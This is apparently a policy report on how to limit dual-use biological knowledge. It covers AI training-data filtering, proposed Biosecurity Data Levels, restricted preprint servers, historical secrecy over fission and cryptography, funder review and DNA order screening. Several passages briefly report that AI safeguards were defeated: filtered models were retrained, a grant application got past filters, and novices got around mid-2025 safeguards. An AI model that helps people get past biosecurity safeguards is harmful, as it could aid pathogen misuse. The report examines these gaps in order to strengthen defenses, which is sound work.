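Filtering affects only what a model has learned, and a model with a search tool can read a paper it never saw in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did poorly from memory but well when given the relevant abstract. A second technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this improvement. Every defense the researchers tried, including this one, failed when they trained the model further and also supplied the abstract.

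O'Brien and colleagues note that people with a search tool can read the material themselves, so a model might add little. But novices made gains with AI in computer-based trials, which suggests that a model does help. Keeping a published method out of training data therefore does little to stop machine synthesis unless the model also has no access to the literature.

A filter that checks documents one at a time has the same weakness as a journal that reviews papers one at a time. If five papers are harmless separately but dangerous together, a precise filter will keep all five. A crude filter that bans the whole subject might catch them, but it would also remove the textbooks and vaccine studies.

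Large datasets are a better candidate for restriction. A model would need thousands of measurements to learn the pattern, so restricting a dataset can deny it something that it couldn't get by looking up a single page. However, Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may work less well on protein models that look up related sequences whenever they make a prediction.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

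In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose to control such data before developers can train on them. They would assign each kind of data to one of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on how much the data would help train an AI model with dangerous capabilities. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond. The paper and a shorter version in *Science* both appeared in February.

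| Tier | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biology | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use and limits on downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Confirmed identity, physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
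| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced versions of such traits, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Advance screening of users and the closest monitoring |

In the secure environments, scientists would bring their programs to the data, and the operator would check the results before releasing them. Hospitals and health agencies already handle patient records this way. For the most hazardous data, scientists might not be able to take out a model they had trained. Some of the other suggested controls are far from ready. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that hidden marks may not survive editing, that monitoring typing habits requires months of records for each user, and that decoy data could end up in honest research.

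The rules would cover only newly created data. That is realistic, since nobody can take back what thousands of laboratories have already downloaded, but it limits what the proposal can do. The sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used to undo their filter would stay public. The controls would matter more for future measurements, especially those linking a change in a virus to a change in its behavior. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs these data most. They admit that some models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, and that the tiers will need revising if this approach keeps improving.

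Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules, with members from AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their data before collecting any, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments. A scientist who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues want the deadline and the right to appeal because NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists can rarely appeal.

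The law would bind everyone, including companies that take no federal money, so it would be broader than the federal policy of July 2026. If Congress didn't act, Bloomfield and colleagues would have NIH write the first version of the rules, and NIH usually enforces such rules through its grants. They regard this as a stopgap, partly because it would miss private laboratories and because NIH would be policing research that it pays for. They don't say what penalty a scientist would face for breaking the rules.

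They also want rules clear enough that two committees would classify a dataset the same way. They criticize earlier policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, yet their own tier definitions use the same phrase. The board would have to replace that phrase with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Lists are easier to apply, but they can miss a surprise like the mousepox result.

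A rule about quantity would come closer to judging the corpus than anything journals do now, because it treats a large collection differently from a small one. But in the example at the start of this section, if the rule exempted any dataset of 100 records or fewer, a hundred laboratories could each publish an exempt dataset and together release all 10,000 records. The board could close this gap by restricting a type of data regardless of quantity, or by counting what is already public, which would require someone to keep a tally.

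### Did more than 100 researchers endorse the framework?

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for governing biological data, and described the proposed tiers as that framework. This appears to be a mistake, because Bloomfield and colleagues write only that the researchers "endorsed data controls" at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists drew up safety principles for genetic engineering. They give no source for the endorsement, but they probably mean an appeal that came out of the conference, Bromberg, Altman and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), which they cite on another point.

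The anniversary conference took place in February 2025. Over the next three months, participants drafted 27 appeals, each of which needed the support of at least a tenth of those who had attended. In the one on AI, they asked for tiered access, among other safeguards, and acknowledged that many of the safeguards were undeveloped or untested. According to Rice University, they suggested "data access levels", but these would sort AI models by risk, whereas the five tiers that Bloomfield and colleagues published about a year after the conference sort datasets. The researchers therefore seem to have endorsed controls in general, which is not evidence that they support these five tiers or a Pathogen Data Board.

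### What would happen in an outbreak?

In an epidemic, doctors and vaccine makers urgently need the data that the upper tiers would restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, doubts that this exception would take effect soon enough.

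Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The essay suggests that much of this work might have belonged in BDL-3 or BDL-4. Under the definitions in the table, even the first genome would probably have counted as BDL-1.

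An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions in January, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and the panel might not have met by then. Bloomfield and colleagues could reply that approved scientists can still get restricted data, but a laboratory that had never studied coronaviruses would have needed approval first, and a delay of weeks would have mattered.

An automatic rule would handle this better than a panel. For example, data on any virus newly found in people could stay open unless the board voted to restrict them. This would give up some security, because the board couldn't take back anything published in the meantime. That seems a reasonable trade for a virus that is already spreading, since the people trying to stop it greatly outnumber those who might misuse the data. The rule would help less with viruses that circulate in animals and might infect people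 later, like the bird flu strains that caused the 2011 dispute.

### Other countries and repeated measurements

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. Otherwise a laboratory abroad could publish the restricted kind of data, and American developers could download it the same day. They hope for an international agreement and point to the Human Genome Project, in which many countries agreed to share data. Sharing benefited all of them, but an agreement to restrict data is harder to keep, because a country that stays out can attract scientists who dislike the rules.

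A laboratory with enough money could also repeat the restricted measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that producing biological data takes more money and expertise than training a model, so restricting data should stop more people than restricting computers would. This is persuasive about novices and small groups, who could spend $80 on computing but couldn't run a virology laboratory. It is much less persuasive about a government with its own laboratories. Restricting data, like withholding a method, would also stop working if somebody else published the same measurements, which cheaper laboratory equipment would make more likely.

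### Pressure to pool scientific data

American policy, by contrast, is moving toward giving AI systems more data. The Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in late 2025, aims to speed up discoveries by training AI systems on very large scientific datasets. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, wants a single point of access to government-funded biological data. NSCEB's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* argues that datasets are often worth more in combination than separately. Combined datasets are often more valuable to an attacker too.

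Jon Judd, a policy fellow at the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), tries to reconcile the two aims in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026). Judd warns that records that are low-risk separately could together reveal a patient's identity or help somebody reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics. EBRC describes the May 2026 memo as independent, so its proposals are not necessarily the consortium's.

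Judd wants Congress to fund a trial that the Department of Energy's national laboratories would run. Each agency would keep its own data, and scientists would search all the agencies' data through one system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would design standard labels for the data, including one for risk. A single agreement with three levels of access would replace the many that scientists now have to sign. At the first level, which would cover most data, scientists would only have to click to accept the terms. For the second, an institution would have to confirm that the scientist works there. The third would add conditions for particular hazards, such as biosafety credentials for detailed data on select agents.

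Judd's most useful idea for the problem of scattered pieces is to monitor use across all the datasets, which could reveal someone collecting pieces that fit together. But this would cover only federal data, and the people monitoring it would have to know which combinations to look for. Judd would also leave most sequence data open, while Bloomfield and colleagues would put new sequences from many viruses in BDL-1. The government would have to settle that disagreement before it could label anything.

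Judd cites the UK Biobank, which has health and genetic data on 500,000 people, to show how much pooled data can help. In April 2026 the Biobank found that someone was offering its data for sale on Chinese shopping websites. BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports that the records, which didn't include names, had come from the Biobank's controlled platform. The British and Chinese governments helped get the listings removed, and the Biobank paused access to its data. UK Biobank (2026) apologized for being too slow to police how researchers used the data. A pathogen database would face the same risk, and removing a listing doesn't recover any copies already sold.

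Stricter systems make such leaks less likely but are less useful for AI. NIH's All of Us program, Judd's model for the trial, keeps individual health records inside its own computing platform. When the National Academies examined the program, scientists could train an AI model on the platform but couldn't export it. That restriction would be hard to accept for a developer who wants to combine those records with data from elsewhere, as the Genesis Mission intends.

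Security rules can also slow people whose work poses no risk. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* describes a scientist at the University of Louisville who wanted only brain scans and questionnaires from a large NIH dataset. New rules meant to protect the genetic data applied to the whole dataset, and the scientist's group lost access for two months because the university's servers didn't comply. A pathogen database could avoid this by setting restrictions file by file, so that scientists who needed only harmless records wouldn't have to meet the conditions for dangerous ones.

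## What would a restricted preprint channel look like?

A biologist who posts a worrying result on bioRxiv gets a public date and credit for the work, but anyone can read the details. Withholding the paper protects the details, but somebody else may then get the credit. A restricted preprint channel would be a server that records the paper's date and authors at once, to protect the biologist's claim to credit, but shows the text only to vetted readers, for a time or permanently.

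Nobody appears to run a restricted preprint server for biology, and there seems to be no detailed published plan for one. CEPI, the vaccine funder, sees growing interest in managed access for publications that might contain dual-use information, and for data and AI tools. Microsoft's arrangement with IBBIS holds back the sensitive files of a study whose main article is open. A restricted server would hold whole papers, most of which no journal had yet reviewed.

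### Four designs

A restricted preprint channel could be a holding queue, where only reviewers can read a paper until they release it. It could also be a members-only archive, where approved scientists can read one another's papers and outsiders see nothing. A server could instead publish each paper's title, authors and abstract and make readers apply for the full text. The most formal version is a closed journal, which has referees and editors like any other journal but circulates only among approved readers.

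| Design | What outsiders see | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Holding queue | Nothing until release | *Physical Review*'s wartime papers on fission |
| Members-only archive | Nothing | A plan of 1939 for sharing fission manuscripts, which failed |
| Public abstract, controlled full text | Title, authors, date and summary | NIH's dbGaP, for data; only an idea for hazardous preprints |
| Closed peer-reviewed journal | Little or nothing | US government journals for classified or controlled research |

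The database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) holds genetic and health data from thousands of studies. Anyone can read a description of each study. A scientist who wants the individual records has to describe a project, get a signature from an official at their institution and wait for an NIH committee to approve the request. The committee usually grants access for a year at a time.

Until 2008, NIH's dbGaP archive publicly listed the frequency of each genetic variant in whole groups of participants. That year, geneticists showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could combine many thousands of these frequencies to tell whether that person had taken part, though no single frequency revealed this. NIH then restricted access to the frequencies, and reopened most of them in 2018. An archive can therefore respond to an unforeseen risk from combining data, but it can't recall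 copies already made, and ten years is a long time to keep a precaution in place.

A preprint server could also refer authors elsewhere, as the data repository Dryad does, if there were somewhere suitable to send their papers.

Closed journals have existed for decades. The National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, started its classified *NSA Technical Journal* in 1956 and has since released many of the articles. The Defense Department has a peer-reviewed journal for research it has not cleared for public release. Such journals give authors referees, readers and some credit, but nearly all the readers work for the government or its contractors. A university virologist usually could not submit papers to these journals or read them.

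### The fission papers

In 1935 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in England, thought a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and feared what governments would do with it. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes a letter in which Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm for the idea.

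Szilard tried again in 1939, after the discovery of uranium fission. He and his allies sent Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris a telegram proposing a more complete scheme. Authors would submit papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had found what first. The journals would delay printing until everyone was sure that no harm would follow, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival American laboratory agreed to support the plan, and Szilard's group brought in John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*.

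Joliot's group refused. They believed in open science, and they expected somebody to break the agreement and take the credit, which might also cost them the money to develop nuclear power. As far as they could tell, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia University were behind the scheme. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the bomb project, adds that they probably also refused because one American letter had gone to *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Physicists went on publishing for about another year.

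The war made physicists more willing to delay publication. On February 14, Tate (1940) told Szilard that he had forwarded Szilard's manuscript on a chain reaction in uranium and carbon for publication. Szilard then held it back at the government's request. That April, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American journals, and editors were soon sending the committee papers they had doubts about.

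In January and March 1941, *Physical Review* received two letters reporting the discovery of plutonium. It printed them in April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes the correspondence that led to their release. Tate, the journal's editor, had a list of 18 withheld letters and articles, and all the authors wanted them published. He judged the letters by what they added to Smyth's book, and concluded that they revealed nothing it had not already indicated. A former head of the bomb project's declassification committee told him that he had no legal duty to ask anyone, but that a prudent editor would. By then it was probably too late to stop the letters. Two of the plutonium authors, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1951, so the five-year delay did not deprive them of credit.

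Withholding may also have slowed the German program. American physicists kept quiet about their finding that carbon would work in a reactor, while German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement, relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much the missing American result mattered. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, inferred that the Americans were probably building a bomb, and warned Stalin.

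The physicists were in a good position to restrict publication because they were at war or expected to be, only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office. No editor in biology handles a comparable share of the field's papers.

### The review of cryptography papers

In the late 1970s, American academics began to publish encryption methods that the NSA wanted to keep to itself. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, first sought a law to restrict such research, but the bill had no chance in Congress, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts. A nine-member committee of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, which also included the agency's lawyer, then worked out a voluntary system.

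Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any proposed cuts or delays and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the agency's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the result. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted about 46 papers handled this way. The NSA objected to two of them, and everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome.

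One committee member, the computer scientist George Davida, opposed the scheme. Officials had already used a secrecy order to stop him from disclosing one of his inventions, then dropped the order. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and that running a security review alongside the journal's own review was risky.

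The system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because uses for cryptography had multiplied. A law article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged it a failure and called for legislation. The harm Inman had feared was smaller than he expected because foreigners adopted the new methods slowly. He said he would now care more about how quickly strong encryption could protect American companies. In the 1980s the reviewing agency's job was to read foreign messages, so publication harmed its work directly, while secrecy hardly affected it.

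Wallerstein warned that the model might not suit other sciences. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency knew the subject thoroughly. bioRxiv alone receives more than 250 times as many papers a year, and no single agency knows all of biology as well.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Secrecy has since returned to the same field. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact discovery dates. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers.

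This is close to a members-only archive, but without a public record of who found what and when. Anthropic does not treat all such work this way. In July it openly described two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither of which affected any system in use. The company seems to decide how openly to share an attack based on whether people currently depend on what it targets.

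The government may want more control. According to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed sources said the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a right to see significant findings first. They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the agency's request, although two of the companies did not mention a pause in their statement. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. A biology server that let a government decide who could read its papers would face the same problem, since many of its authors would be foreign.

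The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* for separating disclosure from research. She accepts that scientists should be careful about how they disclose a flaw in a system people use, particularly when defenders need time to fix it, but she opposes slowing the research. People trust modern encryption because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If honest researchers slow down, their adversaries can still make the discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field's growth. Still, two rival companies separately found weaknesses within months, which is the kind of rediscovery she has in mind.

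Goldwasser's argument for brief secrecy is strongest when defenders can use the result soon. Replacement encryption already exists, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027, so there is a natural time to reconsider the secrecy. A paper on how a virus escapes a vaccine may have no such date. Her case for continuing the research would still apply, but her case for brief secrecy would offer little guidance on when to publish.

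### Who admits readers, and when does a paper open?

Jennifer Gibson of Dryad told the National Academies workshop that tiered access might be fairly easy to build, and that the harder question was who should be responsible for it. She didn't want to leave that responsibility to researchers. For a preprint server, someone has to decide which papers to restrict and which readers to admit, and different people could make these two decisions.

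Deciding which papers to close is the more dangerous power. If a server closed every paper that its screening software flagged, nearly all the closed papers would probably be harmless. So software should only hold a paper while experts look at it. Valda Vinson of *Science* reported a suggestion at the workshop that access could start narrow and widen as people assess the risk. A short queue would do that for flagged papers without affecting the rest.

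The queue needs a deadline. When the National Science Foundation funded the cryptographer Leonard Adleman in 1980, it required him to delay any potentially classifiable results for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. A preprint server could set a shorter limit, perhaps two weeks, and then open the paper unless the experts had given a reason to keep it closed. An author could appeal to a panel made up mostly of outsiders, as the cryptographers could.

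The channel could approve readers much as dbGaP does, with an application, an institution's signature and a committee. The simplest way to keep papers from staying closed too long is to open each one after a year unless the committee renews the restriction and records why. *Physical Review* had no such rule, and the papers it held back because of the war stayed closed for months after the war ended.

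### Credit, and rivals who publish

A scientist who deposits a closed paper may later need to prove when it was written. The server could certify the date of deposit, as *Physical Review* did. An author who doesn't trust the server could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. The string reveals nothing useful about the text, but anyone who later receives the file can repeat the calculation and confirm that the file is unchanged. A match proves that the text existed by the time the hash was published, but not that the result is right.

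Scientists' careers also depend on their papers being read and cited, and a closed paper will have few readers. A public abstract would help, because other scientists could cite it and a hiring committee could see it. This suits a paper whose danger lies in the detailed method, but would not have suited the mousepox study, where the main worry was the result itself. For such a paper, the server could show only the authors, the date and a vague title.

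Eventually another group will post the same result openly. If the server did nothing, the cautious authors would lose credit to a rival, and other researchers would avoid the server. The server should immediately publish the restricted paper's original date. Releasing the full text is a separate decision, because the rival's paper might state the finding in a paragraph while the restricted one gives the whole method. The committee could apply the marginal test and release only what adds little to the open version.

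An author could also abuse priority claims by depositing a dozen guesses and later revealing only the one that turned out to be true. The server could discourage this by having a referee check that each closed paper reports finished work, and by eventually publishing a record of every deposit, including the wrong ones.

### Should AI systems read the archive?

A restricted server would have to keep its papers away from the programs that gather text for AI companies. Requiring a login is safer than posting a notice against them, because a program can ignore the notice. Approved readers could also leak a paper by pasting it into a commercial chatbot. The access agreement should forbid that or list the tools that readers may use.

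The server's staff would have a good reason to let an AI system read everything, because it could check whether each new deposit supplies a piece missing from the closed papers and the open literature. With this check, staff would be reviewing part of the corpus rather than one manuscript at a time, as they would if the server only stored papers under restricted access.

But a system that could find the missing piece could also assemble the whole set for anyone who gained access to it. The operator could run it on computers with no internet connection, let only a few people use it, and limit it to reporting which experts should see a new paper. Nobody seems to have tested such a system on hazardous papers.

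### What the law allows

A private server in the United States can restrict access to papers with little risk under the First Amendment, which limits the government rather than private publishers. A constitutional problem arises if officials force scientists to use the server. In 1977 a lawyer at Stanford University concluded that publishing cryptography research would not in itself break federal law. Corrigan-Gibbs thinks it unclear whether a prosecution under the arms export law would have survived a free-speech challenge. Officials have a stronger legal position when they attach conditions to a grant, as the National Science Foundation did with Adleman's.

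Export law could penalize authors for restricting access to their papers. American rules largely exempt information that anyone can obtain and fundamental research that scientists are free to publish. A paper that only vetted readers can see is not public, and an author who has agreed to keep it closed may lose the exemption for fundamental research. If the paper contains controlled technical details, such as how to produce a listed pathogen, showing it to a foreign scientist could then require a license, even if that scientist works in the United States. Posting the same paper openly would often be legal. Officials have applied these rules to academic work before. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) mentions restrictions on presenting research at open scientific meetings inside the country, because foreigners might hear it. A restricted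 server would therefore need clear guidance from the Commerce Department before it admitted foreign readers.

Freedom-of-information requests matter mainly if a government runs the server. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that data in the hands of a private research group were not federal records, even though federal grants had paid for the research. Papers on an agency's own server would probably count as federal records. The agency could refuse to release classified papers, but it usually can't classify university biology, and it has no general exemption for dangerous unclassified material. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Court held that the Navy could not use an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps and data about stored explosives. A state university would be subject to its state's records law. A private nonprofit is therefore the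 easiest host, although its only legal recourse against a reader who leaked a paper would be to sue for breach of the agreement.

### Authors can go elsewhere

No American law would stop most authors from posting on a personal website instead of using the server. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, whose papers had alarmed the NSA, told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers facing a publication ban would "give 100 talks" before submitting anything. When three of his colleagues at MIT offered to mail a report on their new encryption system to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, 7,000 people requested it.

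James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford note that preprint servers could coordinate when one of them flags a paper, because only a few are prominent (Laboratory Equipment's *Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science*). This would stop an author from taking the paper to another of these servers, but not from posting it on a website or in a code repository. That gap matters less because a restricted server is mainly for authors who already want to be careful. Joliot's group turned Szilard down partly because they expected careful people to lose credit. A server that reliably protected that credit would remove one reason for refusing.

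### An archive worth stealing

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the AI companies' cryptography work. A restricted archive of hazardous biology would also attract thieves, who would find the hazardous papers already separated from the rest of the literature.

Scattering protects closed papers, just as it once protected open ones. Suppose all five pieces in the five-piece example are in closed papers, and thieves have a 2% chance each year (an invented number) of breaking into any one place that holds them. If a single archive holds all five, the chance that thieves get the whole set within ten years is about 18%. If five institutions hold one piece each and the break-ins are independent, the chance is about 1 in 5,000. For the single archive to be as safe, its yearly chance of a break-in would have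 to be roughly a thousand times lower.

If instead four pieces are already public and only E is closed, one break-in is enough to complete the set wherever E is kept, so a single well-guarded archive is safer than a university server with ordinary security. The operator should therefore accept few papers, and send any that fit together to different custodians who share a record of applicants.

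## Is it better to act before the research is done or after the paper is out?

A restricted archive protects only results that already exist and whose authors agree to deposit them. A funder can act earlier by declining to pay for an experiment. AI companies and DNA manufacturers can act later, when somebody tries to use what the papers contain. Each of them has information that an editor doesn't, and when a hazard is spread across several papers, this may matter more than how early they act.

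### Reviewing the plan

Preprints had weakened review at publication well before AI systems could search the literature on an amateur's behalf. Smith and Sandbrink argue in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022) that preprints may end whatever gatekeeping role journals had. One analysis they cite found that 68% of preprint servers screened or moderated papers before posting them. Authors compete for places in particular journals but have little reason to prefer one server to another, and can pick one that doesn't screen. Smith and Sandbrink also know of a paper that bioRxiv declined over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv, whose published account of its moderation did not mention security.

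Smith and Sandbrink suggest checking research at the start, through preregistration. Scientists who preregister a study deposit a dated plan before they begin, so that readers can later compare the plan with the published study. The registry could also ask about possible misuse and request a fuller hazard assessment in risky fields. Journals could later ask for evidence of that assessment. iGEM, an international competition in genetic engineering, already requires a safety and security form.

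For a registered report, a journal sends the introduction and methods to referees before the experiment. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results, as long as the scientists follow the plan and interpret the results reasonably. Smith and Sandbrink want editors to add a biosecurity expert to the referees when a plan looks risky. The expert could suggest a safer design or advise against the work altogether while the scientists can still easily change course.

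However, a promise to publish could commit a journal to releasing a dangerous result. If the mousepox researchers had used this format, their plan to make mice infertile would probably have passed, and the journal would then have had to publish the alarming result. A journal would have to reserve the right to reconsider on security grounds. Registries also usually make plans public, which could draw attention to a dangerous idea before anyone had tested it. Smith and Sandbrink recognize a related risk, that publishing a referee's objections might show readers how to misuse the work. They also concede that both formats suit studies that test a definite hypothesis, while the biology that raises concern tends to be exploratory.

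### Reviewing the grant

Unlike a registry, which can only ask questions, a funder can withhold money. The US government has withheld its own money from dangerous gain-of-function research since July 2026. It also wants to control the risks of privately funded research, but that would take a new law from Congress, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. Many other countries are further behind. Smith and Sandbrink cite a health security index in which only 1% of countries had appropriate oversight of dual-use research on especially dangerous pathogens.

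NTI and CEPI launched the Bio Funders Compact in June 2024 to bring in more funders, including charities and investors. Signatories promise to review proposals for biosafety and biosecurity before paying for them, and to check afterwards that the scientists follow good practice. They also agree to write a plan for doing this, put a person or team in charge, and share what they learn. In August 2026, NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* page still listed only the three organizations that had signed at the launch (CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio), although NTI's *How Funders Can Make Life Science Research Safer and Faster* calls the compact a "growing coalition". All three seem to work on epidemics or health security already, and the funders who most need encouragement to adopt these practices have not signed.

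The compact has so far led to meetings and a guide. NTI and CEPI held the first forum for funders in October 2024, and at the second, in May 2025, participants compared ways to weigh risks and benefits (NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*). NTI has not reported how many proposals the signatories have changed or refused as a result.

The 2025 guide sets out a three-step review. The funder first spends a few minutes checking whether a proposal involves a pathogen known to cause epidemics, a change that could make a pathogen more dangerous, or an agent with unknown risks. If it involves none of these, the biosecurity review ends. Otherwise, the funder asks whether the laboratory can do the work safely, whether it has minimized the risks, whether the benefits are large and fairly shared, and whether a safer method would answer the same question.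 The last step covers safeguards, including how to handle sensitive findings before publication.

This is a sensible way to judge one project, but it would not catch the five-paper problem. Projects A to D might all leave the review at the first step, and so might E if it were dangerous only in combination with the others. Checking a funder's own files wouldn't help much either. If ten funders each paid for a random tenth of the projects in a field, the chance that one of them paid for all five would be 1 in 10,000.

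A funder could instead compare each proposal with the published literature, as an editor could do with a manuscript. If the comparison showed that E was the missing piece, the funder could refuse to pay for producing it, leaving nothing to leak. But a proposal describes what scientists hope to find, so the comparison would be less reliable than one made after the results are known.

### Limits on what an AI system will answer

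If a user asks an AI model to combine five papers, the company that runs the model can check the combined answer before the user reads it. Editors rarely get this chance, because they see such combinations only when somebody submits a review article. The company can also change its filters at any time, and the new filters apply even to questions about papers published decades ago.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that the company also said protein design and other research biology capabilities were not generally available in its most capable model. Anthropic expected such capabilities to speed up the development of treatments, but warned that without strong safeguards they could help people do dangerous research.

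A company that keeps a capability off general access can still offer it to scientists whose identity and purpose it has checked. This is tiered access to answers instead of files, and unlike the provider of a restricted dataset, the company can keep watching what approved users do. But checks on identity and purpose can miss risky work. The scientists in Anthropic's September report were real researchers with plausible projects, and one of them got a whole grant application past the filters because it was about weakening a virus.

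The evidence on novices is not very reassuring either. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, most participants who used AI reported no trouble getting around mid-2025 safeguards. Even a filter that nobody can bypass directly may miss someone who collects the pieces through separate questions or from several companies.

None of this applies to a model that people can download and run on their own computers, because its developer doesn't see the questions or the answers. Steph Guerra of RAND told Owens that open biological tools and data, many of them from universities, worry her more than those of drug companies, which already restrict access. Rules such as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would limit what future open models can learn, but wouldn't change the models people already have.

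### Screening orders for DNA

Many ways of turning a published result into a living agent involve buying synthetic DNA, and the manufacturer can screen an order without knowing which papers the customer has read. Two customers who reached the same dangerous sequence by combining different papers would place the same order, so screening works equally well whether the hazard came from one paper or many.

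Screening works only if the software recognizes the sequence, and Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI redesign can prevent this. Screening can catch someone who reaches a known danger by an unexpected route through the literature, but it may well miss a danger that nobody has listed.

Screening of nucleic acid orders began with the manufacturers. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to the alarm over the synthetic poliovirus of 2002, after which private organizations wrote screening software that companies could choose to use. Federal guidance followed in 2010. Edward You, who worked on the guidance for the FBI, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that officials wanted to know what people were ordering and with what intent, but did much less about the second.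 Intent is especially important when an order looks ordinary by itself.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders a condition of federal funding for life-science research. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that approved software hasn't authorized, with a limited exception for offline use. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

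A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy doesn't require suppliers to screen every customer, though a supplier may find that simplest. Screening is still voluntary for much of the American market, because privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from a supplier that never sought certification. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

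In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of a story in *Science*, 王 reports that experts mostly welcomed the policy but wanted more. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected it to make misuse harder but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall noted that it applies only in the United States, leaves out machines that laboratories already own, and doesn't cover the many other ways of altering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get enough money for the work. A later administration could also revise the policy, which is one reason NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that binds every supplier.

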